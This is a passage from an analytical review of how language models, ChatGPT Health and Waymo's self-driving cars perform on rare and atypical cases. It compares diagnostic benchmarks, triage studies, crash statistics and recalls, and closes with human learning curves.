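Reasoning training helps most with problems a model already solves some of the time. Longer thinking helps most with problems that take many steps, provided the model has read the question or image correctly.

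On misleading cases, whether longer thinking helps depends on how the model uses it. The model may notice that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may build an argument around an irrelevant detail. Reasoning training could change the model's default answer. Even if the model is right only 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one correct answer for training to reinforce. The training would have to include misleading cases with answers that a computer can check. It would also need ordinary cases, because without them the model may learn to avoid the obvious answer.

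## Medical tests on rare and atypical patients

Doctors have identified a long tail of over 10,000 rare diseases. Each affects few people, but together they affect between 3.5% and 8% of the population. Genetic testing can often confirm which disease a patient has, so researchers can compare a model's diagnosis with a definite answer. But the scores can depend as much on which patients researchers choose as on which model they test.

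### Language models against an older program

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found that large language models had not reached the diagnostic accuracy of older tools. They tested seven models on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. Each model received the patient's age, sex and a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature, and returned a ranked list of diseases. Exomiser, a program widely used in diagnostic laboratories, received the same findings and compared them with curated profiles of known diseases.

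The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser. The right disease was in the top ten in 36.8% of cases for o1-preview and 58.5% for Exomiser. Exomiser can also use a patient's DNA, which Reese and colleagues left out to keep the comparison even. In an earlier study of 4,877 patients that included genetic data, Exomiser ranked the right gene first 82.6% of the time.

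The comparison may still favour Exomiser, because the case collection and the disease profiles draw partly on the same papers. In a later version of the collection, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026, *One Score, Two Decisions*) found that for 61% of the patients with the rarest diseases, the paper describing the patient was also a source for the disease's profile. They built a simple program that matches findings to profiles, and its accuracy on these patients fell from 49% to 26% when they removed findings that came only from the patient's own paper. A stricter control lowered it to 5%. Language models may have been trained on the same papers, so the overlap could have helped them too.

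The models that Reese and colleagues tested are also old, dating from 2023 to early 2025. In Jiang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on was right for 22.4% of patients with the rarest diseases, while Exomiser was right for 13.3%. The model returned no answer for 90 of the 939 patients, but counting those as wrong lowers its score only to about 20%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Exomiser had to name a gene and the model had to name a disease. Still, when neither has genetic data, Exomiser's lead has probably shrunk or disappeared.

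Models may also contain more information about rare diseases than their diagnoses reflect. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, asked six models for the typical features of 10,892 diseases. The models' lists overlapped little with curated lists, yet a conventional program for ranking diseases performed nearly as well with the models' lists as with the curated ones. The models did less well when they made the diagnosis themselves.

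### Do newer models gain more on the rarest diseases?

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 15 studies, found that systems ranked the right disease first in 43.3% of cases. This average means little because accuracy differed so much between collections of cases. It was 52.0% on RareBench but only 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, the collection that Reese and colleagues used. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million made up 29% of the diseases in RareBench and 53% of those in Phenopacket Store.

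Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Such diseases made up 30% of a third collection, about the same share as in RareBench, but the best scores there were only 16% to 20%. That collection had one patient per disease, while parts of RareBench have many patients with the same disease, so a model that diagnoses one disease well can get many cases right. Nguyen and colleagues also rated all 19 results in the analysis at high risk of bias, usually because the cases might have been in the models' training data.

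Jiang and colleagues tested the same models on rarer and less rare diseases, so their study is more useful for comparing rates of improvement. They call a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in 100,000. The ratios and odds in the table are calculated from their published scores.

| Comparison | Errors, less rare | Errors, ultra-rare | Error ratio | Odds of being right, less rare | Odds of being right, ultra-rare |
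|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 63.5% to 59.4% | 98.3% to 95.7% | 1.5 to 1.6 | up 1.2-fold | up 2.6-fold |
| OpenBioLLM, 8 to 70 billion | 63.5% to 59.5% | 96.4% to 93.3% | 1.5 to 1.6 | up 1.2-fold | up 1.9-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 without reasoning, 284 billion to 1.6 trillion | 59.5% to 51.8% | 84.2% to 81.4% | 1.4 to 1.6 | up 1.4-fold | up 1.2-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off to on | 51.8% to 50.5% | 81.4% to 77.6% | 1.6 to 1.5 | up 1.1-fold | up 1.3-fold |

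The odds rose more on ultra-rare diseases in three of the four comparisons. The last row overstates the difference, because the 90 patients for whom the reasoning model returned no answer were harder than average. Among patients for whom both settings returned an answer, reasoning added only 1.9 points and raised the odds about 1.1-fold, the same as for less rare diseases.

Accuracy changed most between the small models and the newest ones. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, was right on 39.2% of patients with less rare diseases and 4.6% of those with ultra-rare ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning was right on 49.5% and 22.4%. The odds of a correct answer rose about 1.5-fold for less rare diseases and sixfold for ultra-rare ones. The gap in accuracy narrowed from 35 percentage points to 27, while the ratio of the two groups' error rates hardly changed. On this evidence, accuracy is improving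 at least as fast on ultra-rare diseases as on less rare ones.

However, accuracy on the less rare group mostly reflects a few well-known diseases. The group contains 81 diseases, but neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for over a third of the patients, and the five most common account for 60%. A model could learn dozens of the others without changing its score much. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%, much closer to their 1% to 5% on ultra-rare ones.

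A disease that is rare among patients can be common in medical papers. RareArena, another collection, found that accuracy didn't decline with a disease's rarity among patients, and attributed the differences in accuracy to how often papers mention each disease. This fits the earlier results on rare facts, where accuracy depended on the number of relevant documents. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of rarity by matching diseases with similar numbers of published cases. The difference remained, but they found only 13 matched pairs.

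Two other tests show progress on rare diseases but don't compare it with progress on common ones. *DxDirector* reports RareArena scores of 24.1% for GPT-4o, 30.2% for o1-preview and 33.0% for o3-mini. The last two are reasoning models, so part of the difficulty is probably combining the findings, not just recalling the disease. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* Newer generations of models scored up to 2.3 times as high as older ones. The best model scored 38.6%, though the training data may have included summaries of the episodes.

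Fine-tuning helps much less with diseases outside the training set, so learning one rare disease apparently does little to help a system with another. Nguyen and colleagues report that a fine-tuned system was right on 47.6% of patients whose disease had appeared in its training set, but only 7.0% of patients whose disease had not. A system that looked up information instead of being fine-tuned was right on 13.8% of that second group.

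### A common disease and a rare one

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage. The models saw only the medical history at first, and then the examination and test results.

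Accuracy on COPD was between 82% and 93% throughout. On the rare disease, extra information raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 32% to 71% and Doubao's from 36% to 79%, which closed most of the gap with COPD. The remaining mistakes on the rare disease often came from ignoring negative findings, such as a normal test result that should have ruled out a diagnosis.

The study compares only one common disease with one rare one, so it can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. COPD has clear diagnostic criteria, while relapsing polychondritis affects several organs and would be harder to recognise even if it were common. The four models date from about the same time, so the study doesn't show whether newer models improve more on one disease than the other.

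### Patients whom specialists couldn't diagnose

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is an American programme for patients whose illness other doctors could not explain. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) gave two models the intake summaries of 90 patients who later received a diagnosis. Half had waited more than seven and a half years for it.

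GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for twelve patients (13.3%) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for nine (10.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. The network's physicians had found the diagnosis for five (5.6%) by reviewing the clinical information. The study reports that GPT-4o did significantly better than the physicians, but its test treats the physicians' 5.6% as exact, even though that rate is also based on only a few diagnosed patients.

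The comparison is also a little unfair to doctors. The network only sees patients whom ordinary doctors failed to diagnose, so almost any new attempt will look good beside theirs. The same problem arises when a new model is tested on questions that an older model got wrong. Even so, listing the right disease for one in eight of these patients, at three cents each, would be useful if specialists could check the suggestions.

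### Hard published cases and real emergency patients

In other tests, a model from 2024 did better than physicians on difficult cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested o1-preview on 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series researchers have used to test diagnostic programs since the 1950s. The model ranked the right diagnosis first in 52% of cases and included it anywhere in its list in 78%. On 101 of the cases, it beat physicians from an earlier study.

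It also did better than GPT-4 on 70 of the puzzles, giving an exact or very close diagnosis for 88.6% of them against GPT-4's 72.9%, which is 2.9 times the odds. Memorised answers probably don't explain much of the model's score. It listed the right diagnosis for 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could be chance.

Brodeur and colleagues then randomly selected 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians each read the records as they stood at three stages and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

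| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the emergency department | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to hospital | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model's lead was largest when patients first arrived and their records contained the least information. This is good evidence that o1 could match or beat these two physicians at diagnosing from written records. But doctors normally also see and hear the patient, and two physicians can't represent the whole profession.

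These results are much better than the rare-disease scores, even for the same model. The September 2024 version of o1-preview ranked the right diagnosis first in 52% of the journal's puzzles but only 23.6% of Reese and colleagues' cases. The puzzles are detailed narratives, and physicians graded the answers. Reese and colleagues supplied only a list of findings and graded answers with a program that matched disease names. Their cases were also all genetic diseases, while the journal's puzzles cover medicine more broadly.

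Published hard cases differ from unselected patients in ways that affect a model's score. Journals print instructive cases with a confirmed diagnosis, so patients who never got a clear answer are missing. A clinician has also already removed most of the irrelevant facts from each account. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this editing may make models look better than they would with ordinary records.

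Rare diseases are also more common in journal cases than in ordinary practice. Suppose a set of findings is 20 times as likely with a certain rare disease as with a common one. If a journal prints equal numbers of cases of the two diseases, the rare disease is the correct diagnosis in 95% of the cases with those findings. If an emergency department sees 10,000 patients with the common disease for each one with the rare disease, that figure falls to 0.2%. A model that favours unusual diagnoses will therefore do well on journal cases but alarm many ordinary patients by wrongly suggesting a rare disease.

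Models score lower in tests on hospital records. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) drew rare-disease cases from real clinical notes and found that models did far worse than earlier studies reported. Nguyen and colleagues report that a system combining several AI agents was right on 73% of patients in a curated collection and 29% of those in a collection from hospital records. The curated collection's tidier descriptions may explain only part of this difference, because the two collections also cover different diseases.

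The journal did not select the Boston patients, but there are too few of them to measure errors on rare cases. If a kind of case occurs once in 1,000 patients, a sample of 76 has about a 7% chance of including even one. Even if 5% of patients were atypical, the sample would include only about four. A model could match o1's performance on this test and still fail on all of them.

### Emergencies without the usual signs

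ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people on how urgently they need care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 short patient descriptions, or vignettes. For each one, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Each vignette had 16 versions with different details, such as the patient's race or whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

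The study, published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. But it made no errors on four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. This looks like the expected pattern of good results on typical emergencies and bad results on atypical ones.

But the 52% comes from just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each condition appears in two vignettes, one with measurements such as blood tests and one without. Each of the four vignettes has 16 versions, which gives 64 responses, and 33 of these were too low. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. One reviewer also pointed out that the variations hardly changed the answers, so the 16 versions of a vignette are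 far from 16 independent tests.

The rate also depends heavily on which emergencies the test includes. Adding the 128 responses on textbook emergencies, all correct, would lower the share of emergencies rated too low from 52% to about one in six. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails in real use, because the vignettes were not chosen to match the mix of emergencies that users describe.

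The asthma responses do suggest a real weakness. In one, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, but then gave weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the system recognises classic emergencies but not those that are still developing. That is plausible, but two conditions are too few to establish it. The textbook cases were also tested more than two weeks later, possibly on an updated version of the system.

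A relative's reassurance mattered mainly in borderline cases. With it, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% without it. The study reports that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was slim, at 21 of 40.

### The same emergencies in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette but varied the wording of the question and how the model had to answer. The table shows how often the models chose the emergency department for the four disputed vignettes. Two AI judges sorted the free-text answers into the four levels, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

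| Vignette | Original format, answer by letter | Patient's own words, free-text answer | Patient's own words, answer by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
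| Share rated too low | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The 50% is close to the original headline figure, but it overstates how often the models told these patients to wait a day or two. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they usually counted this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours.

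Free text can also reduce errors. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma description, three models chose emergency care, the right answer, in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, and in every attempt when they could write freely. Both Claude models were right every time in either format. The effect of format on the error rate therefore depends on the model and the case.

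In their replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They also collected new answers for each format, so the difference may come partly from real changes in the advice and not just from how the judges scored it.

The symptoms-only asthma case remains a problem in every format. Either all the models underestimate it or the answer key is too strict. The physician who checked the replication thought same-day care was appropriate, but the three physicians who wrote the key had worked from clinical guidelines and agreed closely with one another. Even with asthma excluded, ChatGPT Health rated ketoacidosis too low in 5 of 32 responses (16%). The six other models never did so in 24 attempts in the original format.

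So the replication gives reason to doubt that 52% is a general failure rate, but not that ChatGPT Health made the specific mistakes. The vignettes are also a milder test than MedEinst, whose cases contain a deliberate trap. ChatGPT Health was wrong because the usual signs of an emergency were weak or missing, as they often are in real patients.

Accuracy fell overall when measurements were missing. On the 30 vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health was right 77.9% of the time with measurements and 54.6% without. In the original format, the six other models scored 86.7% with measurements and 76.9% without, but those scores cover all 60 vignettes, including borderline ones where either of two answers counted as right. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed the measurements but kept the answer key, and the symptoms alone may not always justify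 the original answer.

### Judging before all the facts are in

Doctors often have to act before they know what is wrong, and some tests measure how well they reason in that situation. In a script concordance test, the doctor reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then gets one new piece of information and judges whether it makes the diagnosis more or less likely. The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts, because there is no single correct answer.

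*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* used 750 of these questions to compare four models with more than 1,500 medical students and doctors. GPT-4o was the best of the models, scoring 63.6%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior trainees or fully qualified specialists.

o1-preview scored only 58.5%, less than GPT-4o, although it did much better than GPT-4o on RareArena. One possible reason is that reasoning training rewards a model for reaching a definite answer, while many of these questions call for a small change of opinion. That is only a guess, and the models are two years old. Agreement with a panel is also an imperfect measure, since a model that weighed the evidence better than the experts would lose points for it.

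*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, took 21 models, up to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, step by step through 29 cases from a medical reference work. At the start of each case, the models had to give a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms so far. They often failed more than 80% of these questions. Once they had all the information, they named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study.

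The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is, because a model passed a question only if it chose every correct option and no wrong one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, it will fail the question 83% of the time. A final diagnosis usually leaves less room for this kind of partial mistake. When Rao and colleagues used a statistical model to analyse accuracy on individual questions, differential diagnosis was about 21 points below final diagnosis, which is a substantial gap but smaller than the failure rates suggest.

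Rao and colleagues also switched off reasoning in every model that had a setting for it. Newer models and those designed for reasoning generally did better overall, but were still weak at differential diagnosis. The study supports the claim that early diagnosis is harder for models than final diagnosis. It doesn't show that doctors are better at early diagnosis, because it included no doctors for comparison.

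It doesn't contradict the emergency department results either. Brodeur and colleagues counted a list as successful if it included the right diagnosis or one very close to it, even if the other suggestions were poor. A list could easily meet that standard and fail Rao's. The more lenient standard makes sense if a doctor will check every suggestion, but a system that orders tests or sends patients home by itself also needs to leave out wrong diagnoses.

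For a patient's safety, the most important entries on an early list of possible diagnoses are the dangerous diseases that a doctor must not miss, even when they are unlikely. Brodeur and colleagues counted these separately in a set of teaching cases. o1-preview typically listed 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians. It had clearly beaten GPT-4 on the journal's puzzles, but with only 18 responses from each model here, the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

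## Self-driving cars and rare road events

Rare failures are easier to count among self-driving taxis than in a sample of 76 emergency patients. By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. An earlier Waymo update reported that the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, so a situation that occurs once in a million miles would come up several times a week. Failures on the road also have physical consequences, and American rules require Waymo to report its crashes.

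### How many safe miles are enough

If a car fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failure in n trials is about e^(−np) for small p, as with unseen items in Hutter's model. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, for example, the bound is about one in 1,000.

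In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. They concluded that developers would need other ways to test safety, because test driving alone could take billions of miles.

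Waymo's cars have now driven close to 275 million miles. Human drivers with that death rate would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low to show a statistically significant difference.

For a rare scene, n is the number of times the cars have encountered it. A scene that occurs once in a million miles would have come up about 271 times, so even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.1%, or one in 90. For a scene ten times rarer, the bound would be over 10%. An excellent overall record can therefore provide little evidence about how a fleet handles the rarest scenes.

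The rule also assumes that the car stays the same. A software update changes it, so miles driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo compares its reported crashes with police records of human crashes in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The table shows the main kinds of injury crash, and its middle column gives the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

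| Kind of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
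| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-back crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. As in the invented example of hard and easy cases, they account for much of the remaining total because they were reduced least.

Many of these crashes are probably other drivers' mistakes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better software can prevent only some of the crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo car from behind.

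The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study is also a useful check on Waymo's figures, because IIHS is an independent research body. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

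Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The whole comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes. It may understate Waymo's advantage because about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported.

The figures for the most severe crashes are less certain. Waymo's 95% reduction is based on three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If the human figure is exact, a 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes there, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

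These comparisons use average drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so they don't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow.

The record is less useful for judging whether errors on rare scenes are shrinking. Waymo had already reported 82% fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, so the reduction hardly changed over the next 100 million. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 95%, but there were so few of these crashes that the change could be chance. Waymo also combines crashes from all its software versions and sorts them by type, not by how unusual the scene was.

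Many failures in unusual scenes don't appear in the crash record at all, because nobody crashed.

### Driving past stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Because the cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

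Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

This is a misleading case as defined earlier, because moving out of a bus's way is usually right but is wrong when the bus's red lights are flashing. The rule about not blocking buses was older, and the error appeared only when another part of the software changed. An update can therefore create an error on a rare scene even if it improves ordinary driving.

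Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized clearing the road over waiting for the bus. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents, which Topka (2025) cited in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo on 24 November. Topka also asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

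The violations continued after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

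The car behaved at least partly better in this incident than in the fault Waymo had described, because it stopped and asked for help. The correction may have removed the original cause without making the whole system reliable. Five other vehicles also passed the same bus, so human drivers make this mistake too. Comparing the error rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met, as well as how many violations each committed.

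In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

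### A power cut, floods and roadworks

In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

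Suppose one dark signal in 20 leads to a request, and each request takes a minute to answer. Twenty dark signals spread over a normal day would create one minute of work, while 7,000 during a power cut would create almost six hours, much of it at the same time. A car could therefore handle a single dark signal well in every test and still get stuck in a power cut.

The 3/n rule would be misleading here because the 7,000 signals were not independent trials. The cars depended on the same remote staff and on one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment noting that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first.

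Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in groups. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update to help its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively" and said it would improve its emergency procedures.

The later jams had other causes. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the July holiday, and that one caught fire after driving over a lit firework. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused jams in November because they couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm, and that Waymo paused its service in the city.

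In May, Waymo had already told the regulator about a different problem with floods. On faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While Waymo worked on a full correction, it tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA records that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. Getting stuck in a flooded city street is less dangerous than driving into water at speed, but the November storm suggests that the limits did not keep every car away from floods.

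Another recall in 2026 concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could correct the software. Restrictions like these can prevent accidents immediately. Failures fall because the cars meet fewer floods or construction zones, even if they are no better at handling the ones they do meet.

### Practising rare events in simulation

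Developers can test a rare scene in a simulator without waiting for it to happen on the road. If scene i occurs f_i times per mile and the car fails in a fraction q_i of those occurrences, its failure rate per mile is the sum of f_i × q_i over all scenes. Developers can estimate f_i from road records and q_i from simulation.

Suppose another driver swerves into the car's lane once every 100,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every 1,000 such scenes. That is one crash per 100 million miles, so Waymo's entire record would contain only two or three. A simulator could run 100,000 versions of the scene and produce about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the failure rate fairly precisely. The developer then multiplies that rate by how often the scene occurs on real roads, so the extra testing doesn't distort the overall crash estimate.

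Developers can train the software on the same scenes, showing it dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road. The experiments on images suggest that a model may memorise a few rare examples if they are repeated too often. Simulated variations might reduce that risk, provided they differ in ways that matter for driving.

Waymo used simulation to study deaths before its cars had driven enough miles to compare deaths directly. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

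This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes, if the simulated vehicles move realistically. But all the scenes came from crashes that people caused, so the test can't reveal mistakes that only a self-driving car would make. For example, a human driver is unlikely to pass a school bus because of a faulty prediction that the bus driver wants the road clear.

The sum leaves out any scene that nobody has thought of, and so in effect treats its failure rate as zero. Random variation can produce combinations that no engineer planned, but only from elements already in the simulator. For example, a million simulated crossings of a dark junction would not have revealed the San Francisco jam unless the simulation also included the remote workers and the queue of requests.

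Turing's method for estimating the frequency of unseen items gives a rough estimate of how often new kinds of incident will occur. If 20 of 1,000 recorded incidents are the only ones of their kind, the next incident has about a 2% chance of being a new kind. The method doesn't estimate how dangerous that incident would be, and it assumes that driving conditions stay the same. Waymo's conditions have changed as it has expanded to 15 American cities. Its cars keep meeting situations they have no scripted response to, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

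## How human experts learn rare and atypical cases

A remote worker can help when a Waymo car's software can't confidently interpret a scene, and a doctor can check an AI system's diagnosis. Both arrangements assume that people handle unusual cases better than the software does. But people also learn from experience in which a few kinds of case are common and most are rare, so their errors on rare cases may shrink just as slowly.

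### The power law of practice

Practice makes people faster at a task, with large gains early and smaller ones later. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that this speed-up follows a power law in tasks as different as making cigars and reading inverted text. If T is the time a task takes after n attempts, then

T = A + Bn^(−b),

where A is the fastest time the person could ever reach, and B and b are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in practice cuts the avoidable time, T − A, by the same factor.

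The main alternative to the power law is an exponential law, T = A + Be^(−cn), in which each attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable time. *Refining the Law of Practice*, by Evans, Brown and colleagues, explains that the power law came from averaging over people whose individual curves fit an exponential better, a result that Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort published in 2000. Averaging over items has a similar effect in Hutter's model. When Evans and colleagues compared more curve shapes, the data from most kinds of task supported a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly at first and exponentially later.

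The two laws predict very different gains from late practice. Suppose someone starts ten seconds slower than their best possible time and is one second slower than it after 100 attempts. Getting within a tenth of a second of it takes about 9,900 more attempts under a power law, but only 100 more under an exponential one.

Both laws describe speed, though, and a doctor can get faster at reading scans without getting better at spotting a disease they have never encountered. The resemblance to AI scaling laws is therefore suggestive at most.

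### How soon learning slows down

Trainee doctors' accuracy also rises quickly and then more slowly. Eighteen trainee paediatricians each judged 234 X-rays of children's ankles and got feedback after every one. The share of abnormal X-rays they caught rose fastest between the 21st and 50th cases and was still rising slowly at the end.

Waechter, Reading and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation*, followed 314 medical students who were learning to recognise 14 heart rhythms from short tracings. They fitted this curve to the scores on a later exam, which used new tracings:

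accuracy = 88% × exp(−0.51 × exp(−0.47M)),

where M is the number of practice sets completed, each with one example of every rhythm. The curve gives 53% with no practice, 75% after 34 tracings and 81% after 56, and it never goes above 88%. Students chose how much to practise, so the keener ones may have pulled the curve up.

In *Improving Skin Cancer Diagnostics Through a Mobile App*, Nervil, Ternov and colleagues (2023) asked Danish primary care doctors to diagnose 500 skin lesions from pictures within eight days.

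| Task | Fastest improvement | Accuracy late in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Children's ankle X-rays | Cases 21 to 50 of 234 | 60% of abnormal X-rays caught, averaged over all cases so far |
| Heart rhythm tracings | Roughly the first 56 | Exam scores level off at 88% |
| Skin lesions | First 100 of 500 | 53% of diagnoses right, up from 42.5% |

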